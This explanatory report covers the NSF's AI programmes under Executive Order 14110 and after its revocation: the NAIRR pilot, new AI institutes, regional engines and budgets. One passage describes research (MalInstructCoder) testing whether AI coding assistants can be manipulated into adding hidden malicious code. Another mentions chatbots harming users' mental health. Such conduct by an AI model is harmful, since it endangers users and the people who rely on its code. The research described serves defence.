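# The National Science Foundation's AI Funding under Executive Order 14110, 2023–2024

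## What did the order tell NSF to do, and what did revoking it change?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", which gave US federal agencies instructions on AI. A handful of these went to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the non-medical research at American universities. Biden told NSF to launch a shared pool of computing and data for AI researchers, to set up new research institutes and a regional innovation programme focused on AI, to support privacy technology, and to favour AI in education and training. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then, four of NSF's five deadlines under the order had passed, and the fifth was three months away.

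Congress created NSF in 1950. It works mostly by giving grants, and about 80 per cent of its money goes to colleges and universities, according to *IMHO*, a newsletter essay on the agency's budget (Widder, 2026).

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. A president can use one to tell an agency which of its lawful powers to use first, and by what date. It cannot supply money, because the Constitution leaves appropriations (legal permission to spend from the Treasury) to Congress. Biden acknowledged these limits in the order's last section. Agencies were to act within existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations", and nobody gained a right to sue NSF or any other agency for missing a date or failing to act.

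### The tasks and their deadlines

NSF's main tasks are in sections 5.2, 6 and 9 of the official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden set the deadlines in days from signature, which come out as these dates:

| Deadline | Task for NSF | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2024 (90 days) | Launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing, data, models and training | 5.2(a)(i) |
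| 27 February 2024 (120 days) | With the Department of Energy, fund a Research Coordination Network for privacy research | 9(c)(i) |
| 28 March 2024 (150 days) | Fund and launch at least one NSF Regional Innovation Engine that prioritises AI-related work | 5.2(a)(ii) |
| 26 June 2024 (240 days) | Engage with other agencies to find uses for privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) | 9(c)(ii) |
| 22 April 2025 (540 days) | Establish at least four National AI Research Institutes beyond the existing 25 | 5.2(a)(iii) |
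| None | Prioritise available resources for AI education and workforce development | 6(c) |

A National AI Research Institute is a centre that several universities run together on one AI theme, typically for about five years. A Regional Innovation Engine is a regional coalition that NSF pays to turn research into local industry and jobs. A Research Coordination Network grant pays for researchers to meet, share information and set common standards, but not for the research itself. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let people analyse or share data while limiting what anyone learns about individuals. The order's definition, which AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces, includes homomorphic encryption (computing on data that stays encrypted) and synthetic-data tools, which generate artificial records to replace real ones.

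The tasks varied considerably in how much they demanded. The NAIRR task was the most detailed. Agencies that NSF picked as partners had 45 days, until 14 December 2023, to report what computing, data or expertise they could contribute, which left NSF another 45 days to put a pilot together. Even so, Biden asked only for "an initial integration" of these resources. The Engine had to prioritise AI, but work on research, "societal" or workforce needs would all count. The June 2024 privacy task required NSF to talk to agencies and identify opportunities, then to favour, "where feasible and appropriate", research that would help agencies adopt PETs. The education task would have been hard to fail, because it set no deadline, target or funding amount and applied to "available resources" in "existing programs".

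Biden attached no dollar figure to any of the NSF tasks. Executive orders can include dollar figures, and elsewhere in this one he specified up to $2 million in prize money for small-business accelerators.

NSF also had a supporting role in other departments' work. The Department of Energy was to coordinate with it on a pilot program to train 500 new researchers by 2025. The Commerce Department was to coordinate with it on testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems under controlled conditions. The State Department and the US Agency for International Development were to involve NSF in a global AI research agenda. Biden also told NSF to use the results of an earlier US–UK prize challenge on privacy-enhancing technologies, and he gave its director a seat on a new White House AI Council, which was to coordinate work across the whole order.

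### Where the authority and the money came from

The wording of the tasks shows that much of this work was already under way. The new institutes would add to the existing 25, the NAIRR pilot would follow the recommendations of a task force that had already reported, and the education money would go through programmes that NSF already ran.

The main AI statute behind these tasks is the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. As codified in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, it has separate sections on the NAIRR task force, on the institutes and on NSF's AI research and education. According to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, Congress asked NSF to fund AI research and education and to set up a task force to explore whether a NAIRR was feasible. A bill to establish the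 NAIRR formally, the CREATE AI Act, cleared the House committee in 2024 and was reintroduced in 2025, but it has not become law. The pilot is probably the task where Biden went furthest beyond what Congress had already requested, because Congress had asked for a study of the NAIRR and not for the resource itself.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $81 billion for NSF over five years, including money for a new Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which runs the Engines. But an authorisation only approves a level of funding. The money itself comes from separate appropriations laws each year, and those provided far less. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars. All the authorised sums, the other figures up to fiscal 2025 and the 2026 request come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The 2026 appropriation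 comes from *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, and the 2027 request comes from the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Authorised in 2022 | President's request | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 8.84 (9.88 with a one-off supplement) |
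| 2024 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 9.06 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 9.06 (8.83 after a cancellation) |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 3.9 | 8.75 |
| 2027 | 18.9 | 4.0 | Not settled as of 5 December 2026 |

Biden signed the order a month into fiscal 2024, which began on 1 October 2023, and four of the five deadlines fell in that year. NSF's regular appropriations rose by 2.5 per cent from 2023 to 2024, slightly less than inflation, but its total funding fell by about 8 per cent if the supplement is counted. The second comparison seems a fairer measure of what NSF could spend. Science lobbyists also use it when they ask for $9.9 billion to return NSF to its 2023 level, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). By either measure, Congress added nothing on the scale of the new assignments, and Biden did not ask it to. His first budget request after signing the order, sent in March 2024, sought $1.1 billion less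 for NSF than the one before.

Congress did not pass the fiscal 2024 budget until March 2024, after the order's first two deadlines. Until then NSF ran on stopgap funding, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, typically bars agencies from starting activities that were not funded the previous year. NSF therefore had almost no options other than building on existing programmes and borrowing other organisations' computers.

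Pressure on NSF grew after the revocation, though the administration's plans largely spared AI. In March 2025 Trump cancelled $234 million that Congress had provided for research facilities. For fiscal 2026 he proposed cutting NSF's budget by 57 per cent but raising its AI funding slightly, to $655 million from about $636 million in 2024. AI's share of the agency's budget would have risen from 7 to 17 per cent. Congress refused most of the cut. Its committees also directed money to two of the programmes in Biden's order in the reports that accompany spending bills. The Senate committee specified $30 million for the NAIRR pilot and the House committee $25 million, and each specified about $200 million for the Engines.

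The 2026 budget also moved money between research directorates. Widder calculates that the main research account was $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026, but that the technology directorate's share rose by 46 per cent while the six older research directorates together lost 16 per cent.

Even when Congress appropriates money, NSF may not spend it, either. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that NSF withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget. NSF also reportedly lost a third of its staff, whom it needs to choose and supervise grants, between January and July 2025.

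For fiscal 2027, Trump has again asked for about $4 billion for NSF, with the same $655 million for AI. The House bill would provide $7 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would provide $8.8 billion. In *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, McKenzie (2026) calls this a modest increase. Current funding runs out on 11 December 2026.

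### Why the announced sums cannot simply be added

NSF's budget has no line for the order. The $636 million for AI in 2024 covers all the agency's AI work, whether or not the order called for it. The only other figures are in NSF's announcements, and they measure different things.

Before making awards, NSF publishes a solicitation, its formal call for proposals, with the amount it expects to spend. Actual spending depends on the proposals it receives and that year's budget. Many of the published amounts are ceilings. The House Science Committee cites an offer of "up to $100 million" for a network of remotely operated laboratories, and NSF could honour that offer while spending much less. When NSF announces awards, it usually gives each project's total over its whole life, which may be five years, even if it commits the money one year at a time. The firmest number is the obligation, the amount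 NSF has legally bound itself to pay. Adding a solicitation's estimate to the awards it produced counts the same money twice.

Partners' money is a further complication. In one AI project, a set of open models for science, NSF is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker NVIDIA $77 million, so a headline figure of $152 million would be about half federal. The federal share is much smaller for the Engines. NSF's 2027 budget request lists an initial NSF investment of $135 million over two years in nine Engines, an average of $15 million each, and matching commitments of more than $1.5 billion from companies, nonprofits and state and local governments, more than 11 times NSF's investment. Commitments may not have been paid yet, and some partners give computing time, software or services instead of cash. The value of these gifts depends on who sets the price, since a cloud company that donates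 computing with a list price of $1 million gives up less than $1 million.

### The revocation and the review

Trump revoked the order in a single line of Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which rescinded 78 Biden-era actions.

Revoking the order had a narrow immediate effect on NSF. It removed the presidential deadline for the four institutes and the open-ended duties, such as favouring AI education and research on privacy-enhancing technologies for government use. The White House council that was meant to monitor progress also lost its legal basis. NSF's own powers come from statute, so it could still fund institutes, Engines and privacy research.

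Revoking the order did not cancel grants that NSF had already signed, because NSF's authority to make these agreements with universities comes from an act of Congress and the money comes from an appropriation. But federal grant rules allow NSF to end a grant early under the grant's own terms, including because it no longer fits the agency's priorities, and NSF ended many grants that way in 2025. Grants paid in yearly instalments also depend on NSF having money for the next instalment.

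Trump dealt with past actions separately. In the same order that revoked Biden's, he told two White House policy directors to review all agency actions under the 78 items and "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. Three days later, the Trump administration's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Executive Order 14179, added a second review, specific to AI, in section 5. Three presidential advisers were to identify actions under the Biden order that conflicted with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed.

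For NSF, that could have meant withdrawing a solicitation before making any awards, rewriting the priorities for the next competition, or trying to end existing grants. Most of its tasks were unlikely targets, since it is hard to see how giving American researchers more computing power or founding more AI institutes would hinder American dominance in AI. The education task was a more likely target because of Biden's wording. Its stated aim was "a diverse AI-ready workforce", and Executive Order 14148 also told agencies to stop carrying out what Trump called "radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

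Shortly afterwards, the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) described the full effect as still under assessment. It is unclear whether the reviewers ever published a finding on NSF. Trump set no deadline for the section 5 review beyond "immediately" and did not require the reviewers to publish the results. He singled out only two documents for revision, both White House budget office memoranda on how agencies themselves use and buy AI.

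The administration's later actions suggest that the review did not count against NSF's larger AI programmes. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Trump commissioned in Executive Order 14179, recommends building on the NAIRR pilot and prioritising AI skills in education and workforce funding. In its budget request of April 2026, NSF cites Executive Order 14179 in support of its AI spending.

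## What was the NAIRR Pilot, and what has become of it?

The NAIRR Pilot gives researchers and teachers in the United States free use of computers, data and AI models that belong to federal agencies, universities and companies. NSF launched it on 24 January 2024, four days before the deadline in Biden's executive order. The pilot is still running, although the order is no longer in force and the pilot's planned end date has passed. It started with 35 projects and has supported more than 800. But it is still far smaller than the service its designers proposed in 2023, and Congress has not written it into law.

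### The plan that came before the order

The task force that Congress requested in the 2020 act began work in June 2021. Four of its 12 expert members came from government, four from universities and four from private organisations. The task force released its final report on 24 January 2023 (White House, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report*, 2023), exactly a year before NSF launched the pilot.

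In its 2023 report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, the NAIRR Task Force argued that much AI research now needs more computing power and data than people outside rich companies and universities can usually get. It proposed a federated service, in which many organisations would own the computers and data, and researchers would reach all of them through one website. One federal agency would host the NAIRR, a steering committee from several agencies would set its direction, and a separate operating organisation would run it day to day.

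The Task Force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion was for resources, with $750 million of new investment every two years and each batch lasting six years. The operating organisation would need another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation would cost $5 million a year.

The Task Force's timeline began with Congress authorising the NAIRR and appropriating the money. The Task Force also described a pilot that agencies could start in parallel, to get researchers some resources sooner. Biden took up the pilot, but Congress has never provided anything close to the $2.6 billion.

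### The launch

Ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations joined NSF at the launch. The agencies included the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and NASA, and the companies included NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In its announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, NSF called the pilot a "proof of concept to ignite the level of investment needed" for a full NAIRR. It had four parts:

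- NAIRR Open, which NSF led, offered computing and other resources for open research.
- NAIRR Secure, under NIH and the Department of Energy, was for research that needs privacy and security protections, such as work with medical records.
- NAIRR Software looked at how tools and platforms from different suppliers could work together.
- NAIRR Classroom covered education, training and outreach.

NSF has since renamed Open to "NAIRR for Research" and Software to "NAIRR Data and Models". The number of partners has risen to 13 other agencies and 28 outside organisations.

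### How researchers get access

A researcher starts at the pilot's website. Open datasets and open models are available there without an application, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* brochure. Researchers must apply for computing time and for access to certain companies' models through an API (a connection that lets a researcher's own software send requests to the model). If reviewers approve the application and there is enough capacity, the researcher receives an allocation of time or credit on a particular system.

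An allocation lets a team run its experiments but includes no cash, so the team has to find money for salaries and students elsewhere. Teachers can apply too, for example for online tools that let a whole class practise on AI systems.

The first call for computing requests closed on 1 March 2024, about five weeks after the launch, and NSF and the Department of Energy selected 35 projects that spring. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that 50 projects had received positive reviews but that there were not yet enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. NSF opened a second round at the same time, which added more university supercomputers and resources from Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and other partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF, DOE Award 35 Projects First Round Access to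 NAIRR Pilot*.

### Who paid for it

NSF does not appear to have published a total for its own spending on the pilot, probably in part because it built much of the pilot from resources it was already funding. The machines on offer included Delta, Frontera and Bridges-2, all NSF-supported supercomputers, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

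Congressional committees wanted NSF to spend $25 million to $30 million on the pilot in fiscal 2026. That is probably a better guide to the pilot's size than the $249 million spent in fiscal 2025 by the NSF office that manages the NAIRR, which covered all the office's programmes (NSF, 2026). NSF awarded $1.8 million to Internet2, a university networking organisation, to run the pilot's 2026 annual meeting, according to the award record, *Bringing Together the NAIRR Pilot Community*.

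Companies and nonprofits have mostly pledged services instead of cash. NSF lists seven pledges with a dollar value:

| Partner | What it pledged | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $24 million of cloud computing, plus software, training and expert help | $30 million |
| Microsoft | Credits on its Azure cloud | $20 million |
| Datavant | Tools and staff for linking records while protecting privacy | $2.6 million |
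| Vocareum | Online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students | $2.4 million |
| OpenAI | Model credits for safety and social-impact research, and access for minority-serving colleges | Up to $1.25 million |
| Omidyar Network | Computing, staff time and expertise | $0.5 million |
| OpenMined | Cloud credits for work with sensitive data | Up to $0.5 million |

These pledges total about $57 million, 87 per cent of it from NVIDIA and Microsoft. NVIDIA's pledge covers two years, according to its *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*, but NSF gives no period for the others. Even if partners delivered all $57 million within two years, that would be about 8 per cent of the $750 million the Task Force wanted for each two-year round of resources. The amount researchers used may also differ from the amount pledged.

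Other partners did not give a dollar value for their offers. Amazon Web Services promised credits for at least 20 projects, and Anthropic offered 10 researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. The cloud company Voltage Park later made one of the largest of these pledges, a million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which is equivalent to running about 114 chips nonstop for a year.

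### How many projects it has supported

The initial 35 projects were within NSF's first forecast of 25 to 50. By September 2025 the pilot had reached over 400 research teams, according to NSF. Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* reported nearly 600 research projects that December, and NSF reported over 800 in September 2026. The pilot had also reached 6,000 students by its second anniversary review.

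Bruch (2026) gave a higher figure in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, written for the San Diego Supercomputer Center in September 2026. By that count, the pilot had connected about 900 "research teams and educators". The most likely explanation is that this count includes teachers who used the pilot for their classes, while NSF counted only research projects. But NSF has not used these categories consistently. In September 2025 it described the same 400-odd users as "research teams" in a news release and as "research teams and educators" in a solicitation.

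The pilot has therefore roughly doubled in a year, but the exact numbers are not comparable. They are also a poor measure of how much computing people received, because a small starter allocation and a large one each count as one project.

### Research on safe and trustworthy AI

At the launch, NSF named research on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" first among the pilot's initial priorities, ahead of healthcare and of environmental and infrastructure sustainability. It is unclear how many of the early projects fit this description. NSF's two-year review, *NAIRR at 2 years*, gives no count. Two of the five projects it features clearly fit, but NSF chose all five as highlights, so they are not a reliable guide to the other 600 or so.

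One of the two projects came from the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, where researchers studied AI coding assistants, which write software from a user's instructions. They built a system called MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could subtly manipulate an assistant into adding malicious code to output that still looked normal. According to NSF, they uncovered a new security risk, in which attackers target the AI system rather than the software it produces. The other, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, is meant to let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models.

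NSF has since reworded the pilot's aims and no longer presents safety research as the starting point, though it is still part of the NAIRR. In 2025 NSF listed four goals for the NAIRR, of which the first was to speed up discovery and innovation and the last was to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust". The Task Force had also listed four goals, including "increase diversity of talent", which NSF now words as expanding the AI workforce.

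### What happened after the revocation

The pilot continued after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. University of Arizona HPC's *NAIRR Pilot Meeting 2025* (2025) describes the pilot's first annual meeting, held near Washington that February. In July the administration recommended in its AI Action Plan that the government create a lean and sustainable organisation to operate the NAIRR. The pilot now had the backing of a second president, and NSF has cited the plan in most of its NAIRR announcements since then.

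On 2 September 2025 NSF published *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a solicitation for a NAIRR Operations Center. It offered one award of up to $35 million for up to five years. According to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. Full proposals for the centre were not due until February, and NSF kept the pilot running in the meantime.

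NSF awarded the full $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which announced the award on 1 September 2026 and will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two centres will build a single national website for the NAIRR, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, train and support users, and gradually take over suitable functions from the pilot. NSF plans to review performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

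The award averages $7 million a year. NSF ruled out spending it on research projects, the hardware researchers use, or competitions to select and fund new resources, so the supply of computing for researchers still depends on what agencies and companies contribute.

The new centre is most comparable to the operating organisation the Task Force proposed, which would also have left most of the hardware to others. That organisation would have had $55 million to $65 million a year, roughly eight or nine times as much as the centre. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because NSF pays separate teams to run parts of the pilot and the centre will not take over their work immediately.

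The gap in resources matters more for researchers. The Task Force wanted an average of $375 million a year for computing, data and software. The $30 million that the Senate committee proposed for the pilot in 2026 would have covered 8 per cent of that if NSF had spent it all on such resources.

In other respects the Operations Center follows the Task Force's design quite closely. It has a programme office at NSF, a multi-agency steering committee and an outside operator that connects machines owned by others. The centre's leaders have adapted to the new administration's priorities. Its deputy director, Ashley Atkins, told Bruch that the centre aligns with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In autumn 2026 NSF renamed its AI web pages *Super Intelligence* to comply with a Trump executive order of 29 September. The pages still list the NAIRR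 Pilot.

### The regional hubs

NSF is also trying to get states and donors to pay for more computing. On 4 August 2026 it announced what it called a $100 million initiative, the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. The solicitation, *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), lists anticipated funding of $40 million to $100 million. NSF expects to make about 10 awards per round, typically of $4 million to $12 million over five years, with no more than one per state or region.

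NSF will pay for each hub's coordination, technical staff and training but, as with the Operations Center, not for its computers. Each hub is a consortium of universities, usually with companies, charities and state or local governments, and its members must raise all the money for computing, data and software. The first deadline was 4 November 2026, so it is too early to know how much computing the hubs will add. States that already have money for AI computing seem best placed to win, because applicants must show that they have the resources or are acquiring them.

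### Is it large and secure enough?

The most obvious criticism of the pilot is that it was too small. Even in its first months it could not accommodate all the well-reviewed projects, and the $57 million in donations that were given a dollar value is small next to the Task Force's plan. NSF replied at the launch that a pilot only had to prove the concept and attract investment. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is less convincing now because the pilot has shown demand and the large investment has not followed.

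The pilot also relies heavily on companies, which decide what to give, to whom and for how long. Anthropic's offer was for climate researchers, and much of NVIDIA's consists of its own cloud service, software and training, which may turn researchers into future customers. NSF argues that the partnership fills a gap that neither government nor the private sector could fill alone, and the partnership does give academics access to commercial models that NSF could not build itself. The number of outside partners has grown since the launch, with no sign of a general withdrawal. But two companies account for so much of the priced total that the pilot would suffer if either let its pledge lapse.

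The NAIRR has no permanent statute. Some advocacy groups say it needs legal authorisation and sustained funding to last, according to Legis1. NSF has made the Operations Center's continued funding depend on NAIRR priorities, performance and available money, so a future director or a tight budget could end that funding. A law would make the NAIRR harder to abolish but would not by itself fund it, and the pilot has already continued through a change of president without one.

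The main bill to provide that statute is the CREATE AI Act, which passed committees in both chambers in 2024, as Axios (2024) reported. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in March 2025. According to OpenMined's *Two Years In*, the new version would let the NAIRR accept private donations. This would give the pilot's reliance on companies a firmer legal basis without reducing it. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026, with an amendment to make NAIRR resources work together.

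A Senate version followed on 29 April 2026 and went to committee, according to BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026). It would require NSF's director to establish the NAIRR within a year of the law taking effect. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a draft AI bill from June 2026 that would also write the NAIRR into law and let it accept cash, services and property from companies. The draft would override state AI laws for three years, which is much more contentious than creating a shared computing service.

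None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so supporters of the CREATE AI Act may soon have to introduce it a third time.

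## Did NSF create the four new AI institutes and the AI-focused regional engine?

NSF created four new institutes, but it announced the last two on 29 July 2025, about three months after Biden's deadline and six months after Trump revoked the order. It had also opened the competition for them before Biden signed the order. The regional engine came two months before its deadline, but it works mainly on regenerative medicine, and AI seems to be a small part of what it does.

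### How NSF chooses and pays for an institute

NSF picks the subjects first and then asks universities to compete. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), the solicitation that led to the new institutes, offered $16 million to $20 million per institute over four to five years. It had three themes: AI for astronomy, AI for discovering new materials, and "Strengthening AI", which meant making AI systems more reliable and more likely to do what people intend.

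Each team first submits a short preliminary proposal, with six pages for the research plan. Reviewers' verdicts at this stage are only advisory, so a team can submit a full proposal even if NSF discourages it. The finalists then present their plans to the reviewers in a "reverse site visit", instead of hosting the reviewers on campus. For the materials and Strengthening AI themes, NSF expected the process to take about 15 months, from January 2024 to April 2025.

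Partners pay part of the cost. The Simons Foundation, a private charity that funds mathematics and science, agreed to pay half the cost of the astronomy theme. The chipmaker Intel contributed to the materials theme, and the bank Capital One contributed to the Strengthening AI theme, but NSF does not appear to have published how much either company gave.

NSF limits the role of the companies that help fund the institutes. They cannot join a proposal in the theme they are funding or sit in on the review. After the review, NSF may show them the leading proposals and hear their views, but it makes the final decision. The companies get a free, non-exclusive licence to inventions from the institutes they help fund.

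### From 25 institutes to 29

The programme began in 2020 and had 18 institutes by 2022. In May 2023, NSF announced seven more, funded with $140 million from the agency and its partners, bringing the total to 25, according to SSTI's *White House announces three actions on AI*. One of the seven was the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which the University of Maryland leads and the National Institute of Standards and Technology helps to fund. Its researchers study what trust in AI looks like, whether current technical solutions can be trusted, and which policies could sustain that trust.

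The count includes some institutes that other agencies pay for. The Department of Agriculture funds AI-CLIMATE, for example, which was also among the seven.

NSF added these four after the order:

| Institute | Lead university | Announced | Total award | Partner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmicAI | University of Texas at Austin | September 2024 | $20 million | $10 million from Simons |
| SkAI | Northwestern | September 2024 | $20 million | $10 million from Simons |
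| ARIA | Brown | July 2025 | $20 million | Not published |
| AI-MI | Cornell | July 2025 | $20 million | Not published |

The two astronomy institutes are meant to help researchers handle the data from new telescopes such as the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. CosmicAI plans to build an AI assistant that answers scientific questions about astronomical data, while SkAI covers subjects from black holes to the formation of galaxies. In the announcement, NSF said that its AI institutes totaled 27 and supported the goals of Biden's order.

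The Artificial Intelligence Materials Institute (AI-MI) looks for materials for energy, sustainability and quantum technology. The physicist Eun-Ah Kim directs it, according to *Cornell to lead $20M AI-powered materials institute* (2025). One of its main projects is an online platform that combines language models with experimental data, simulations and scientific papers. Princeton University's *Princeton tapped as partner for new NSF-funded AI Materials institute* (2025) lists the university as one of five higher education partners.

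In July 2025, NSF announced $100 million for "five National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes" and a central hub without saying which institutes were new, which has caused some confusion. The trade publication R&D World wrongly called the institutes new, while Davidson (2025), in *UT to Lead the Next Gen of AI* on the University of Texas website, wrongly described all five as renewals.

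In fact, two were new and three were continuing. The clearest account comes from the hub itself, NSF AIVO (2025), which connects the institutes and is based at the University of California, Davis. It lists ARIA and AI-MI as new. The other three all dated from 2020 and received money for a second phase:

- The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML), at the University of Texas at Austin, works on the methods behind generative AI.
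- The Institute for Student AI-Teaming (iSAT), at the University of Colorado Boulder, builds AI partners that help groups of schoolchildren learn together.
- The Molecule Maker Lab Institute (MMLI), at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, uses AI to design and make molecules such as drugs and catalysts.

NSF's computing directorate also referred to "five new and continuing" institutes in a later newsletter. Only $40 million of the $100 million was for new institutes. IFML's renewal was worth another $20 million, according to the Austin Journal's *NSF renews $20M grant for UT Austin's artificial intelligence institute*. That leaves about $40 million for iSAT, MMLI and the hub.

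Together, the four new institutes will cost $80 million over about five years. The Simons Foundation is paying $20 million of that, so NSF's share is at most $60 million, or roughly $12 million a year. That yearly amount is about 2 per cent of what NSF spent on AI in 2024.

### Did the order make a difference?

NSF reached the 29 institutes that Biden had asked for, but only after the revocation had removed his deadline.

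The order probably contributed little to the result. NSF published the solicitation on 1 August 2023, three months before Biden signed the order. Preliminary proposals for the astronomy institutes were due on 31 October, the day after he signed, so the teams must have done nearly all the work on them without knowing what he would ask for.

NSF's original plan was also slightly more ambitious than Biden's. It expected to fund at least five institutes: two in astronomy, one in materials and two or more in Strengthening AI. It expected to announce the last group in April 2025, the month of Biden's deadline. The White House probably took the deadline from NSF's timetable and set the number just below what NSF already hoped to fund.

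The order may still have helped. All of NSF's plans depended on available funds, and its total funding fell in 2024. A presidential target could have protected the institutes when managers chose what to cut. This is more plausible for the astronomy institutes, which NSF announced while the order was in force, than for ARIA and AI-MI. By July 2025, NSF was instead citing Trump's AI Action Plan and his April 2025 order on AI education.

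### ARIA and the safety of AI assistants

ARIA, the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants, is the new institute most directly relevant to AI safety. Its researchers want to develop assistants capable of "trustworthy, sensitive and context-aware interactions with people", according to Brown University (2025). They are focusing on mental and behavioural health, where a bad answer can do serious harm.

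Ellie Pavlick, the computer scientist who leads ARIA, told The Brown Daily Herald that mental health involves many of the hard problems "that current AI can't handle" (*Brown awarded $20 million to lead artificial intelligence research institute*, 2025). She also said that news stories about chatbots damaging users' mental health had made it more urgent to ask what people want from AI.

The institute brings together computer scientists, psychologists and neuroscientists to study both human and machine cognition. Its premise is that an assistant needs some understanding of how people reason to respond to them well. ARIA's grant runs from October 2025 to September 2030, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. The team held its launch meeting in November 2025, so it is too early to judge the research.

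ARIA almost certainly came out of the Strengthening AI theme, since it does not fit the other two. NSF set three goals for that theme, and applicants had to address all of them:

- **Grounding:** a system should understand the concepts it works with, including its own risks and limitations.
- **Instructibility:** experiments should show that a system changes its behaviour appropriately when people, including non-experts, give it feedback.
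- **Alignment:** what a system does should match the facts of its field, society's expectations and people's intentions. Applicants needed "rigorous plans to evaluate this capability".

NSF also said that proposals relying mainly on larger models and more data would not qualify unless they gave a compelling reason to expect breakthroughs. So NSF was asking for alignment research by name before Biden's order. It had planned two or more institutes on this theme but seems to have funded only one.

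### What has happened to the institutes since

None of the original 25 institutes appears to have closed before NSF reached 29, but NSF had already told one that it would not renew its grant. In June 2025 it emailed the news to Amy McGovern, who directs the AI2ES weather institute at the University of Oklahoma. AI2ES had received $20 million over five years and expected another $20 million, according to KALW (2025). Its researchers work on trustworthy AI for forecasting hail, hurricanes and coastal conditions.

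Unlike the grants that NSF cancelled early in 2025, AI2ES's five-year award had run its full term, and NSF had not promised a second one. NSF gave the institute another year to spend its remaining funds but added no new money. *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* reports that the agency did not explain the decision to FedScoop, but said that further awards "remain possible, subject to appropriations". McGovern said the decision "destroys AI2ES" because it would end the collaboration between seven universities that would not normally work together.

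NSF has renewed at least two other institutes since then. In June 2026 it renewed IAIFI, the physics institute led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for five more years and raised its funding from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*. AI4OPT, an optimisation institute at Georgia Tech, received $20 million for another five years from October 2026, according to *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), a blog post by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software.

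Therefore, 28 or 29 institutes are probably still operating, depending on whether AI2ES has finished spending its money. The number could be lower, because it is unclear whether the Department of Agriculture has renewed the two farming institutes it began funding in 2020.

NSF has given no sign of a new institute competition. In November 2026 its programme page, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, still showed only the three themes from 2023. NSF's large AI competition of 2026 was for the regional computing hubs, and its recent institute funding has gone to renewals. If this continues, the network will shrink whenever NSF turns down a renewal.

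### The regional engine

NSF announced its first ten Regional Innovation Engines on 29 January 2024, 59 days before Biden's deadline. Each would receive up to $15 million over two years, for a total of up to $150 million. An Engine that does well could receive up to $160 million over ten years, so all ten together could receive up to $1.6 billion.

After an initial award, NSF reviews each Engine's progress every year before deciding how much more to pay, though people often quote the maximum as if it were the award. The Wake Forest Institute for Regenerative Medicine (2024), which leads one of the Engines, announced a ten-year grant of "up to $160 Million", but the initial award was less than a tenth of that.

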